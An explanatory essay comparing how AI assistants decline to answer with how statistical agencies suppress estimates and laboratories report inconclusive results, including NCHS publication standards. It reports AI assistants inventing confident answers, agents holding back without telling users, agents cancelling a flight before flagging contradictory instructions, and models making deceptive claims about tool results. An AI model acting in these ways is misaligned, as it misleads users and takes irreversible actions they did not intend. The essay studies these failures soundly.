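# When an AI assistant should decline to answer, and what statistical agencies and test laboratories can teach about it

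## What withholding an answer means in statistics, laboratories and AI

Some organisations whose job is to supply answers have rules for withholding them. Statistical agencies leave figures out of their tables when too few people answered the survey, and testing laboratories report some samples as neither positive nor negative. Designers of AI assistants, which are chatbots and agents built on large language models (programs trained to predict text), face a similar choice about whether an assistant should answer when it would probably be wrong.

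A reader who looks up a small group in *Health, United States*, a collection of federal health tables, may find an asterisk instead of a percentage. *Statistical reliability of estimates*, from the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), explains that the asterisk replaces an estimate that did not meet the agency's rules on sample size and precision. Laboratories also withhold some answers. A laboratory may test for a virus by looking for two stretches of its genetic material. If a sample shows only one, the laboratory has no sound basis for reporting "positive" or "negative", so it reports "inconclusive".

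By contrast, three AI assistants made up answers when Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked them in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", with a stock exchange listing. The Production Guild of Great Britain does use the initials. None of the assistants said that it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters. ChatGPT first said that the initials have different meanings in different contexts, but it then presented its invention as one of the most common, which if anything made the answer sound better informed.

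### Two kinds of silence from an assistant, two from an agency

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller and gets "I can't help with that." The assistant may have no reliable figure, or it may have classed the question as dangerous under its safety rules. The user can't tell which. Giving the product's name and strength might be enough to get an answer if the problem is reliability, but no further detail about the product will help if the problem is safety.

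Abstention means withholding an answer because it would be too unreliable. Refusal means withholding help because the request is judged harmful or forbidden, however reliable the answer would be. Not all researchers make this distinction. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query. It groups the grounds for abstaining under the query (which may be ambiguous or unanswerable), the model's knowledge, and human values, including safety and privacy. This broad definition suits a survey but is much less useful for setting a threshold. If a developer counts all declined requests together and the count rises, the developer can't tell from the total whether the standard for factual answers or the safety rules became stricter.

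Inside AI models, declining for lack of knowledge and declining to avoid harm are distinct but not fully separate. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared the internal activity of two small open models on matched requests, such as a question about a real novel and the same question about an invented one. For each reason for declining, they found a direction in that activity. Pushing a model along that direction made it decline more often, and pushing it the opposite way made it decline less often. The two directions overlapped. In one case, a model that had been unsure who played a certain film character named an actress who does not exist after the researchers weakened the harm direction. Larger models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to test both behaviours after adjusting either. Itai and colleagues warn that trying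 to reduce excessive declining could accidentally weaken safety behaviour.

Statistical agencies make a similar distinction between two kinds of suppression. Reliability suppression means withholding an estimate because it is too imprecise. Confidentiality suppression means withholding a figure because it could identify a person or firm.

Small numbers can raise both confidentiality and reliability concerns, which is probably why people confuse the two, but a confidential figure may be perfectly accurate. Suppose seven residents of a county died of some disease last year. Death certificates give a complete count, so the figure has no sampling error. The online database described in *Provisional Mortality Statistics*, from the US public health agency CDC, would still withhold it for privacy, as it does all local figures that represent one to nine deaths. With 15 deaths, the database would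 show the county's death rate but mark it "unreliable", as it does any rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, because such rates can vary by chance from year to year. By CDC's formula, the relative standard error (the typical size of the chance error as a percentage of the estimate) is 100 × √(1/15), or about 26%.

A mark like that, which leaves the figure in place but warns readers about it, is a flag. Statistics Canada's *Standard table symbols* uses "x" for a figure withheld for confidentiality, "F" for one too unreliable to publish, and a raised "E" for one to use with caution. Authors may use "x" only for confidentiality. The list also has a symbol for laboratory measurements that are above zero but too low to quantify. Figures from the same survey can be treated differently even within one row, as in the sample table on triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, in Canadians' urine. In the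 row for males, the 10th percentile is below the limit of detection and has no number. The median is 8.7 micrograms per gram of creatinine, with no mark, and the 90th percentile is 310 with an "E", because the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 190 to 440.

Some publishers have not distinguished between figures withheld for confidentiality and figures withheld because they are unreliable. One older US federal health table marked both with an asterisk, and its footnote listed reliability, data quality and confidentiality together. The Analysis Function's *Using symbols and shorthand* (2022), which advises UK public bodies, replaced a single category for suppression with "[c]" for confidential and "[u]" for low reliability, after the Office for National Statistics confirmed that suppression was always for one of these two reasons. The State of Oregon prescribes whole sentences, using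 "Value suppressed to protect confidentiality" for the first reason and a statement that the estimate is statistically unreliable because of small numbers for the second. State Cancer Profiles, a US government website, still uses one cut-off for both purposes in its survey data on screening and risk factors, withholding any figure based on fewer than 50 people. This rule is simple to apply, but when a figure is missing, readers learn only that the group was small.

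### Intervals, test results and calibration

A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of samples, usually 95%. *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) puts current cigarette smoking in the United States at 9.1% for 2025, with an interval from 8.6% to 9.7%. For the second half of the year alone, which had fewer interviews, the estimate is 8.8%, with a wider interval from 8.0% to 9.7%. An estimate from a much smaller sample would be too imprecise to be useful. If 9 people in a simple random sample of 100 smoke, a standard exact method gives an interval from about 4% to about 16%.

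Medical tests need different terms because the question is whether one person has a condition. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. To interpret a positive result, a patient needs the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, which neither sensitivity nor specificity provides.

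If 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will find 90 of them. It will also give a false positive to 90 of the 900 who are well, so only half of the 180 positive results will be correct. This share is called the positive predictive value. If only 10 people in the 1,000 were ill, the same test would produce 9 true positives and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 8%. (The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, is above 98% in both groups.) An assistant's record depends on its mix of questions in the same way that the test's predictive value depends on the mix of people. An assistant that rarely errs on capital cities may err constantly on the birthdays of obscure people.

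Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster, whose 70% forecasts of rain should be followed by rain about 70% of the time. Similarly, an assistant that attaches 80% confidence to 50 answers should get about 40 of them right. Statistical methods can also be miscalibrated. NCHS points out that 95% confidence intervals calculated with the Wald method, a widely used textbook formula, contain the true proportion less than 95% of the time.

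An assistant can be well calibrated even when its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to withhold. If it reports 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, its calibration is perfect, but nobody can use those identical scores to pick out the 30 wrong answers.

### Answering less to err less

Two quantities describe how an assistant uses the option to decline. The answer rate is the share of questions it answers, which machine-learning researchers call coverage and diagnostic researchers call test yield. The error rate among answers is the share of those answers that are wrong.

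OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Their answer rates were 99% and 48%. Their error rates among answers were about 76% (75/99) and 54% (26/48), so the newer model was still wrong more often than right when it answered. Its share of correct answers was only 2 percentage points lower than the older model's, while its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower. It was therefore probably declining roughly the right questions, though the comparison is imperfect because the models are different.

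An example with one assistant shows why "in the right places" matters. Suppose it would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it declines the 20 it is least confident about, its answer rate falls to 80%. Whether its error rate also falls depends on how many of its 30 wrong answers were among those 20.

| Confidence ranking | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers |
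|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 10 of 80 | 12.5% |
| Informative | 14 | 6 | 16 of 80 | 20% |
| No better than chance | 6 | 14 | 24 of 80 | 30% |
| Misleading | 2 | 18 | 28 of 80 | 35% |

If the ranking is no better than chance, the assistant withholds 14 correct answers and its error rate stays the same. Declining on the basis of a misleading ranking raises the error rate.

Even an informative ranking gives diminishing returns. Suppose the assistant in the second row declines another 20 questions, of which it would have answered 7 wrong and 13 right. Its error rate among answers falls again, from 20% to 15%, but it loses almost two correct answers for each mistake it avoids, compared with less than half a correct answer per mistake for the first 20 abstentions. How many questions it should decline depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

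C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off in 1970 for pattern recognition systems, programs that sort inputs such as images into classes. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a correct one no penalty, and a rejection (Chow's term for declining) a penalty *c* somewhere in between. If the most likely answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should answer when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. With two classes and *c* = 0.2, an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system says yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, says no when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision. The rule assumes that the system knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method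 for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems it usually doesn't, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best available trade-off.

### Where the comparison is weakest

Designers of AI assistants can learn from statistical agencies and laboratories, which have had to turn this trade-off into working rules. The rules include a cut-off, wording for the reader and a way to count the cases left unanswered. Designers will find it harder to copy what agencies and laboratories know about their own errors.

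An agency draws its own sample, so it can compute how far chance might have moved an estimate. Cohen and Briones (2026) do this in *Health Insurance Coverage* for a national survey of 24,808 adults and 6,051 children, using the known structure of the sample. The calculation covers only some sources of error. A federal government closure disrupted the 2025 survey, and the December interviews never took place. The agency reweighted the data to compensate for the missing month, but confidence intervals don't measure whether people would have answered differently in December. Laboratories are often in a stronger position because they can run a test on samples whose true status a better method (the reference standard) has already established.

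An assistant's confidence usually comes from the same system whose answers are in doubt, and it can change for reasons unrelated to what the system knows. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an extra option to a question can cause models to abstain. The models then said they could not answer questions that they were able to answer, even though their written reasoning contained the correct answer. To find out whether "I don't know" reflects real uncertainty, a developer therefore has to test the assistant on questions with known answers and vary the wording.

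## Sorting the reasons for not answering and choosing what to give instead

When a laboratory can't report "positive" or "negative", the doctor needs to know why, because the reason determines what to do next. If skin bacteria have contaminated a urine culture, a fresh sample will probably give a clear result. If a blood test result falls in the range where healthy and ill people overlap, repeating the test will usually give another result in that range, so the doctor needs a different kind of test. An assistant that replies only "I can't answer that" doesn't help its user decide what to do next.

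### Failed tests and borderline results

In 1987 Simel and colleagues named three kinds of test result that are neither positive nor negative. A result is uninterpretable if the test didn't meet the minimum standard of adequacy. It is intermediate if it makes disease more likely than a negative result would, but less likely than a positive one would. It is indeterminate if it doesn't change the probability of disease. Researchers distinguish intermediate from indeterminate results with the likelihood ratio, which is the share of ill people who get a given result divided by the share of well people who get it. A ratio of 1 means the result gives no information about the disease.

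Many results that doctors call inconclusive carry information. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the results of a study of CT scans for bladder cancer. Scans were inconclusive for 10 of the 148 patients with cancer (6.8%) and 101 of the 599 without it (16.9%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.4, so an inconclusive scan made cancer less likely. About 20% of all patients had cancer, compared with 9% of those with an inconclusive scan and less than 2% of those with a negative one. In Simel's terms, the inconclusive scans were intermediate.

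Shinkins and colleagues make a broader distinction between invalid results, where the test failed, and valid ones, where the test worked but didn't decide the question. One blood test for heart failure measures BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases. In one of their examples, a level below 167 nanograms per litre suggests the patient doesn't have heart failure, a level above 462 suggests they do, and anything in between is inconclusive. If a patient scores 300, repeating the test the next day will give about 300 again, unless a measurement is off or the illness has changed.

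A test that gives an invalid result is often worth repeating, but not always. An ultrasound operator who can't see an appendix because it lies behind the bowel probably won't see it the next day either. A failed test can also be informative. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of heart ultrasound in which whether doctors could read the image was related to the weight of the aortic valve, which rises as calcium builds up. An unreadable image was therefore a clue to the state of the valve, and discarding such images would have excluded an unusual group of patients.

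### Six reasons an assistant may have no answer

Someone sends an assistant a photo and asks, "When will this bridge reopen?" Any of the reasons in the table could explain why the assistant has no reliable date, and each calls for a different reply.

| Reason | What has happened | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Input missing or search failed | The photo didn't upload | Report the failure and ask for the photo again |
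| Question ambiguous or underspecified | The photo shows two bridges | Ask which one the user means |
| False premise | The bridge isn't closed | Correct the premise |
| Answer unknown to anyone | Engineers are still inspecting the bridge, and nobody has set a date | Explain that nobody knows yet, and where the date will appear |
| Answer knowable, but not known to the model | The council announced the date after the model's training ended | Search, or refer the user to the council |
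| Sources in conflict | The council gives May and the contractor gives August | Show both dates with their sources |

The missing photo is like the contaminated culture. The question is fine, and sending the photo again will probably help. The assistant should check for a missing photo first, because without the photo it can't tell whether the question is ambiguous or rests on a false premise.

In the other cases, repeating the question is unlikely to help and may do harm. A patient who repeats a borderline blood test gets roughly the same value. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an assistant that lacks the date may answer May the first time and August the second, and the user may mistake the second date for a correction.

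An assistant can easily confuse a false premise, a question nobody can answer and a gap in its own knowledge, because in each case it has no date to give. But "nobody knows yet" is a claim about the world. If the council announced the date last week, that reply is wrong, and developers should score it as wrong. The assistant needs evidence before saying that nobody knows, such as a statement from the council that the inspection is still under way, and that evidence goes out of date.

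A search can help separate these cases if the developer distinguishes searches that failed from those that found nothing. If the council's website times out, the search provides no information about the bridge. If the site loads and its full list of closed roads doesn't include the bridge, the bridge is probably open. That empty result is informative, as the unreadable heart scans were. A search tool that returns the same blank response in both cases hides this difference from the model.

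### How well models recognise each reason

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test of whether models can identify questions they shouldn't answer. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AbstentionBench contains 35,000 unanswerable questions in six scenarios and showed that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem.

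Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) used its definition of abstention in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* to study what happens when models can search. They assembled 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for length and subject. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about things nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). A model that replied "I don't know" to the Georgia question got as much credit as one that asked which place the user meant. The scores therefore measure whether a model noticed a problem, but not whether it identified the problem correctly.

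Without search, the nine models abstained on an average of 65% of the questions with unknown answers and 70% of those with false premises, but only 28% of the underspecified ones. Search raised their accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered their abstention rate on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of that loss. It abstained on 61% of the unanswerable questions without search and 28% with it. The other eight models' abstention rates fell by an average of only about 2.5 percentage points. Those eight abstained about as often with search as without it when nobody knew the answer, but about 4 points less often on questions with false premises and on underspecified questions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

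What the search finds seems to matter more than whether the model searches. On unanswerable questions, the six models in this part of the study abstained 16% to 20% of the time when the relevant documents all supported some answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when the documents all indicated that there was none. The researchers grouped questions by what the searches happened to find, so the questions themselves may also have differed between groups. Only 13% to 22% of the documents returned indicated that a question had no answer, presumably because people seldom write articles to explain that.

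Xie and colleagues tried several remedies. Adding artificial documents that pointed out the problem raised abstention by just 3.6 points. Changing the instructions worked better. Telling models that they could abstain, showing them examples, or having them first judge whether the question was answerable each raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points. GPT-4o-mini was also more likely to attempt an unanswerable question when it had just dealt with a series of answerable ones.

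Agents act through software tools, so an agent that misses a problem can take a wrong action as well as give a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated work environments. One task in each pair was feasible, and the other differed in a single detail that should have made the agent decline or ask. In one example, the agent had to confirm that a policy document was the approved 2024 draft before writing a briefing from it, but the file was dated 2024 and the official registry gave 2025. An agent scored on a pair only if it completed the feasible task and stopped on the other, so one that always acted or always declined would have scored zero.

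The 17 models scored between 33% and 59.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 almost tied for first place, but with very different habits. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the feasible tasks and stopped on 65.4% of the others, while Opus acted correctly on 76.5% and stopped on 79%. (Two of the study's eight scenarios concern the danger of an action instead of doubt about the answer, so the totals mix abstention with caution about harm.)

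Scores depended heavily on the reason for stopping. They averaged 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool, 33% when its instructions conflicted, and 28% when its evidence conflicted. With conflicting instructions, agents completed 90% of the feasible tasks but stopped on only 41% of the impossible ones.

Models may overlook a problem most often when they have a plausible answer to give, which could explain both this result and the low scores on underspecified questions. Two conflicting records each supply an answer, and "the capital of Georgia" has two good answers, but a missing tool supplies none. Some agents also saw the problem and carried on. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned the evidence.

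A missing image should be easier to notice than a conflict between sources. OpenAI tests whether models notice one by removing the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported that its older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

The next models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a rate of 34% for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2, it gives 54% on prompts with lenient output requirements and 89% on prompts with strict ones, such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys that instruction cannot report that the chart is missing. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 was prioritizing the required format over abstaining. That can explain only part of the increase, since GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 on the lenient prompts.

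Models may recognise a failure more easily when it comes with an error message. When every call to the browsing tool returned an error, OpenAI counted only 9.1% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive, although that test used different questions. Both tests are harsher than ordinary use. In samples of traffic from before the model's release, OpenAI's monitors classed 1.6% of its responses as deceptive in any way, including false claims about what a tool had returned.

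An assistant can become less likely to ask for missing details while its test scores rise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 on one part of a test of health conversations. It lists as one of the model's main weaknesses that it is worse at seeking context when information may be missing. The score on that part still rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, so a developer who looked only at the total would have seen an improvement.

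One possible reason ambiguity is hard to notice is that models may represent it separately from missing knowledge and harm. In the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, Itai and colleagues found a direction for ambiguous questions as well as the directions for missing knowledge and harm. The three were largely separate. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. In one trial, the model had confidently given a wrong date for a bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. After the researchers pushed its activity along the ambiguity direction, it asked which bill the user meant.

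The model's activity differed clearly between harmful and harmless requests, and less strongly between questions about invented things and real ones. Ambiguous and clear questions were much harder to tell apart. Itai and colleagues attribute this to their test pairs, in which an ambiguous question might differ from a clear one only by a missing year. But the difference is often just as small in practice, so the result may hold outside the experiment too.

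### Choosing a form of reply

A user asks when the cinema in a small town closed, and the assistant has little evidence. The simplest honest reply is to decline and give the reason: "I couldn't find a record of when it closed." Giving the reason matters even when the assistant is right to stop. In 17.8% of the runs in which Liu and colleagues wanted the agent to stop, it held back from the critical action but never told the user that anything was wrong, so a user could easily think the task was finished.

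A flagged answer gives the best guess and the reason to doubt it, as in "1962, according to one resident's recollection." Flagging suits questions where the user can check the answer, or where a mistake would do little damage. The flag has to be specific, like those statistical agencies attach to particular figures. A standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it can't help the user decide which ones to check.

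If the exact answer is too uncertain, a less precise one may still be reliable enough. Suppose the assistant gives 1962 a 45% chance of being right, 1961 25% and 1963 15%, and its developer wants it to answer only when it is at least 80% sure. It can't name a single year, but it can answer "between 1961 and 1963", which has an 85% chance of being right. "The early 1960s" is at least as likely to be right, because it includes all three years. This assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, since otherwise the range may only make a wrong answer look careful.

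A less precise answer is more reliable but less useful. "The early 1960s" may be enough for someone writing a short history of the town, but it doesn't help a lawyer who needs to know whether the cinema was open on a particular day in 1962. Statistical agencies sometimes merge small groups to get a publishable figure, and an assistant can likewise give a district's unemployment rate when it has no reliable figure for the village. But it has to mention the substitution, or it has given a wrong answer about the village. A less precise answer, such as a range, doesn't help when the question has a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay.

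Sometimes the assistant can reliably answer only part of a question. For example, it might say, "The cinema opened in 1934 and was still showing films in 1960, but I have no closing date." A partial answer is risky if the user might think it complete. If an assistant knows of two drugs that interact with a patient's medicine and suspects that there are more, it must make clear that the list is unfinished.

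A clarifying question takes the user another turn, so it isn't always the best response to ambiguity. When a question has only two likely readings, the assistant can often answer both: "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the US state." Asking makes more sense when there are many readings, or when the assistant is about to do something it can't undo. Liu and colleagues found that seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, by which time asking could no longer save the reservation.

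A referral is useful if it names somewhere that probably has the answer. "The county archive keeps the local newspaper from those years" gives the user a next step, while "consult a local historian" may not. The assistant needs to check that the archive exists and holds the newspaper, because an invented referral wastes the user's time just as an invented date does.

A developer whose program accepts only an integer has ruled out all these forms, and the GPT-5.2 results show how a model may respond in that case. A safer format has one field for the number and another for the reason a number is missing, much as Statistics Canada's tables have separate symbols for figures it withholds.

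### Attaching a follow-up to the non-answer

Cervical screening shows how useful a non-answer can be when it comes with a next step. A laboratory examines cells from the cervix under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. Sometimes the changes suggest a lesion but are too slight, or affect too few cells, for a definite finding. The laboratory then reports "atypical squamous cells" (squamous cells are the flat cells on the surface of the cervix). *The gray zone squamous lesions* (Kattoor and Kamal, 2022) describes how this category works in the Bethesda System, a standard vocabulary for reporting the results.

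Between 90% and 95% of these reports are qualified as "undetermined significance". For women aged 25 or older, the preferred next step is a test for high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancers. Those who test positive then have a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix with a magnifying instrument. The remaining reports are qualified as "cannot exclude a high-grade lesion", and these women go straight to colposcopy.

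The HPV test helps because it provides a different kind of evidence from another look at the same borderline cells. In screening programmes representative of the US population, about 40% to 50% of women with atypical squamous cells have a high-risk type of the virus, so a negative test can spare roughly half of them a colposcopy. If the clinic collected the sample in liquid, the laboratory can run the HPV test on the same vial without calling the woman back. Similarly, an assistant can run a search before it replies instead of advising the user to run one.

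Neither ignoring the result nor treating every woman who receives it would work well. According to Kattoor and Kamal, a third to a half of high-grade lesions occur in women with atypical squamous cells, but only about one in 1,000 women with the "undetermined significance" result has cancer.

The category was less useful in its 1991 version, which let pathologists add that they favoured a harmless reaction, favoured a lesion or had no preference. Clinicians had no standard follow-up to match these opinions, and laboratories overused the category. The present division dates from 2001 and separates women who need different next steps. A developer might likewise check whether an assistant's "fairly sure" and "not entirely sure" lead users to do different things, because the distinction adds little if they don't.

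Pathologists still apply the category inconsistently, which is one reason laboratories monitor how often they use it. The category can also mix failed tests with borderline ones, because a badly fixed or dried-out sample can make normal cells look atypical. In such cases, Kattoor and Kamal want pathologists to use the report to recommend a repeat smear or other follow-up.

In the merchant assistant of Shopify, an e-commerce company, a coordinating model passes each request to a smaller specialised model, or sub-agent. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two of these sub-agents to give a reason whenever they can't carry out a request. The request may be ambiguous, lack necessary information, require something the sub-agent can't do, or belong with another sub-agent. The sub-agent adds a short explanation, which the coordinator uses to ask the merchant a question, explain the limit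 or send the request elsewhere.

In one example, a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50 years old. The sub-agent had no access to customers' age or gender. Before the training, it searched for customers with the tags "male" and "30-50 years old", and the assistant told the merchant that there were no such customers. A false zero like this is more misleading than no answer. After the training, the sub-agent reported that those filters were unavailable, and the assistant offered to select customers by location or purchases instead.

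To prepare the training examples, the Shopify researchers had several large models sort requests by the reason for declining. Each model agreed with the human labels 88% to 90% of the time. This is more direct evidence that models can tell the reasons apart than results from a test that accepts any kind of abstention. However, the researchers had refined the models' instructions on the same 1,202 requests, so the agreement rates are probably too high.

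Training the sub-agents raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in their instructions, without training, raised it only to 70.5%. Almost all the gain from training came from the sub-agent that selects groups of customers, which should have abstained on about 24% of requests. The other sub-agent, which answers questions about a shop's performance, seldom needed to abstain and hardly changed. The comparison didn't include sub-agents that declined without giving a reason, so we can't tell how much giving a reason helped beyond declining alone.

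In a further trial on 2,000 real requests from June 2026, experts judged 84% of the new system's sessions successful, compared with 71.5% for the existing one. The sub-agents were right to abstain in 93% of the cases where they did. But they abstained on only 70% of the requests where they should have, so the coordinator got no warning about the other 30%.

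## How statistical agencies decide which estimates to publish

An assistant needs a rule for how unreliable an answer has to be before it declines. Statistical agencies write such rules in advance because nobody can judge every percentage in a large report individually. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out the rule that NCHS uses for percentages. This rule replaced a simpler one that had rejected some precise estimates and allowed some very imprecise ones.

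### The 2017 standard step by step

The analyst starts with the size of the sample. NCHS suppresses a percentage if it is based on fewer than 30 people. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give as much information as the actual sample, must also be at least 30. It is usually smaller than the number of people surveyed, because national surveys draw people from selected areas rather than individually from the whole country. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, for example, examines about 5,000 people a year in only 15 counties. Neighbours tend to be alike, so the tenth person from a county adds less information than the first.

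Analysts find the effective sample size by dividing the sample size by the design effect, the factor by which the survey's design inflates the variance of the estimate. *Reliability of Estimates*, a tutorial from the National Center for Health Statistics, gives an equivalent formula, p(1 − p)/SE², where p is the estimated proportion and SE is its standard error. Suppose 200 people took part, 20% of them have some condition, and the standard error is 4 percentage points. The effective sample size is then 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.04² = 100, which means the estimate is as precise as one from 100 people sampled independently. If the formula gives a number larger than the actual sample size, analysts use the actual sample size.

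The effective sample size can be much smaller than the actual one. NCHS's surveys of medical visits in 2009 and 2010 included 1,006 visits for breast cancer, of which an estimated 10.4% were to primary care offices. The effective sample size for that percentage was only 22, so it would be suppressed under the standard. For the percentage of the same visits that were to surgical specialists, the effective sample size was 98, which is large enough. An assistant can overcount its evidence in a similar way if it treats five websites that copied one press release as five sources, when they are worth about one.

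If the sample is large enough, the analyst computes a 95% confidence interval by the Clopper-Pearson method. If the true percentage were at the lower limit, a sample of this size would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least as many cases as this one. If it were at the upper limit, the sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing that many or fewer. For 10 cases among 100 people, the limits are 4.9% and 17.6%. The method is cautious because its intervals generally contain the true value more than 95% of the time. For surveys with a complex design, analysts use a version by Korn and Graubard that replaces the sample size with an adjusted effective sample size.

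NCHS decides most cases by the width of the interval. It suppresses the estimate if the interval is 30 percentage points wide or more, and can publish it if the width is 5 points or less. For widths in between, NCHS suppresses the estimate if the width is more than 130% of the estimate.

Some estimates that pass these tests still go to a clearance official, who decides whether to publish them. A count of zero is one reason for this review. Finding no cases can be informative, especially when a condition is rare, but the relative width can't be calculated because that would require dividing by zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. In 2015, none of the 20,406 babies born to non-Hispanic white American mothers aged 15 to 17 was a triplet or part of a larger multiple birth. The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0 to 18.1 per 100,000, so the official has good grounds for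 publishing the zero.

The other trigger is having fewer than 8 degrees of freedom. In most NCHS surveys, the degrees of freedom are the number of sampled areas minus the number of strata, the groups into which the agency sorted the areas before sampling. They matter because the standard error is itself an estimate. The variance it is calculated from has a relative standard error of about 100 × √(2/df) percent, which is 50% with 8 degrees of freedom and higher with fewer. With fewer than 8, the width of the confidence interval is therefore unreliable.

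In 2013–2014, the examination survey estimated that 47.8% of Asian men aged 60 and over were overweight, with an interval from 36.0% to 59.7%. The interval meets the publication standard, but the estimate still needs review because it has only 7 degrees of freedom.

The table applies the standard to four invented results, each from a simple random sample. It also shows the decision under the older rule used in many NCHS publications, which was to suppress an estimate or mark it as unreliable if its relative standard error was above 30%.

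| Cases found | Estimate | 95% interval | Width in points | Width as share of estimate | 2017 standard | Relative standard error | Older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% | 12.7 | 127% | Publish | 30% | Publish |
| 5 of 100 | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% | 9.6 | 193% | Suppress | 44% | Suppress or mark |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 33.8% to 66.2% | 32.4 | 65% | Suppress | 16% | Publish |
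| 8 of 2,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% to 0.8% | 0.6 | Over 150% | Publish | 35% | Suppress or mark |

In the second row, if 5% of people have a condition, 95% don't, and both intervals are 9.6 points wide. That width is only about 10% of 95%, so the 95% figure passes easily. NCHS would publish it with a footnote warning that its complement, the 5%, may be unreliable.

This is slightly awkward, since any reader can subtract 95 from 100. Some NCHS publications used to suppress both figures if either failed. Parker and colleagues rejected that practice because it could hide important information. In one of their examples, readers would learn that 98.0% of non-Hispanic black children aged 8 to 17 had normal or borderline blood pressure, but a table of elevated blood pressure would omit the other 2.0%.

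### Why NCHS replaced the relative standard error

The two rules give different results for the last two rows of the table because, when a proportion is small, its relative standard error depends almost entirely on the number of cases, not the sample size. In a simple random sample of n people, the relative standard error of a proportion p is √((1 − p)/(np)). When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the formula is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the number of cases. A relative standard error under 30% therefore requires more than about 11 cases. An estimate based on eight cases fails in a sample of 2,000, and it would also fail in a sample of 2 million, where the interval would be less than a thousandth of a percentage point wide.

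The relative standard error is too lenient for large proportions. A result of 6 out of 12 has a relative standard error of 29%, so it would pass the 30% limit on its own. But its confidence interval runs from 21% to 79%, which is too wide to be of much use.

Parker and colleagues found that the older rule and the new standard disagreed in both directions. An estimated 0.5% of non-Hispanic white children had elevated blood pressure, with an interval from 0.1% to 1.6%. The older rule would have rejected this estimate because its relative standard error was 58%, even though the interval clearly shows that the condition is rare. An estimated 53.4% of visits for cancers of the colon and rectum were to medical specialists' offices. The older rule would have accepted this estimate because its relative standard error was only 15%, but the new standard suppresses it because the interval ran from 36.5%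 to 69.8%.

Parker (2022) reports in *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* that the change generally, though not always, led NCHS to present more estimates.

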